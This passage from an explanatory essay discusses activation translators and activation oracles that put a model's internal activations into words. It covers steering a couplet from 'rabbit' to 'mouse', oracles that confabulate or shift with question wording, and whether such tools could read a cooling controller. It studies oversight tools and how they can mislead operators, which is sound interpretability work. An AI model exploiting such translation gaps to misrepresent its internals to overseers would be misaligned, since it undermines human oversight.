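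The translators can also turn text into activations, which matters more for setting goals. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the translation suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half of the time, usually producing a couplet that ended with "mouse" or "house". The experiment shows that a person can change what a network is about to do by editing a sentence, though setting a goal for a machine would need a much higher success rate.

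*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes another kind of translator, a language model trained on about a million examples to answer questions about a different model's activations. These answers need checking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent either way. When asked about a case involving electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. A direct question makes this more likely because its wording suggests what kind of answer would sound plausible. An operator who asked "Is this controller trying to keep people comfortable?" might get a confident yes that had little to do with the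 controller.

Unprompted descriptions also contain errors, which tend to be in the details rather than the theme. For instance, a description of a text about a dynasty may name one of its kings whom the text never mentioned. These descriptions can also reveal more than the model itself reports. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B had to guess facts about a text, such as the writer's age group or native language. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from translations of its own activations than from the text.

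### Translators for a system that never had words

Some alignment researchers hope that such tools will also work on AI systems that aren't language models. Their reasoning, which is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that networks that learn about the same world may develop similar internal representations. Researchers have already converted one language model's representations into another's without matched examples. If this also worked for other kinds of network, engineers could convert those networks' activity into a language model's representations and have the language model describe it.

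This argument is about future AI systems at least as capable as today's language models. Such a system would have learned about much the same world that people write about. A valve controller has learned about one building's pipes, so its knowledge overlaps less with what people write about. Even the hopeful researchers warn that other kinds of AI may generalize differently, and that tests developed on language models might then predict their behaviour poorly.

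Existing translators are also helped a great deal because the system they read already knows English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both of their networks as copies of the model they want to read. *Activation Oracles* does the same with its oracles, which then read only that model or fine-tuned variants of it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also uses a lightly adjusted copy, and it distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words. An oracle can fail to express information that is present in an activation, even in a system that has words for nearly everything.

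The copies wrote nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both networks preliminary training on activations paired with summaries of the texts that had produced them. Another language model wrote the summaries. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even though recovery kept improving.

The formula measures only whether the second network can recover the numbers, so the two networks can use words in any way as long as they agree. Suppose a translator for a cooling controller outputs "cold" whenever a room is hot, and the second network decodes "cold" as hot. The error is zero, but an operator who reads the description will turn the cooling down. In a language model, the word "cold" is already connected with the right activity before training starts, and a KL penalty discourages the translator from drifting from normal English. A controller trained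 on telemetry has no such connection for training to preserve.

The controller's engineers would have to create a translator by pairing the controller's activations with sentences that are true of the plant at that moment. A language model needs these same captions to judge the controller, and a program that writes them can describe only what the sensors record. For many words, the engineers could check the translator afterwards. They could switch off a chiller, walk into the room, and see whether the description changes to "hot" as the room heats up, but to check "comfortable" they would have to ask the people in the room.
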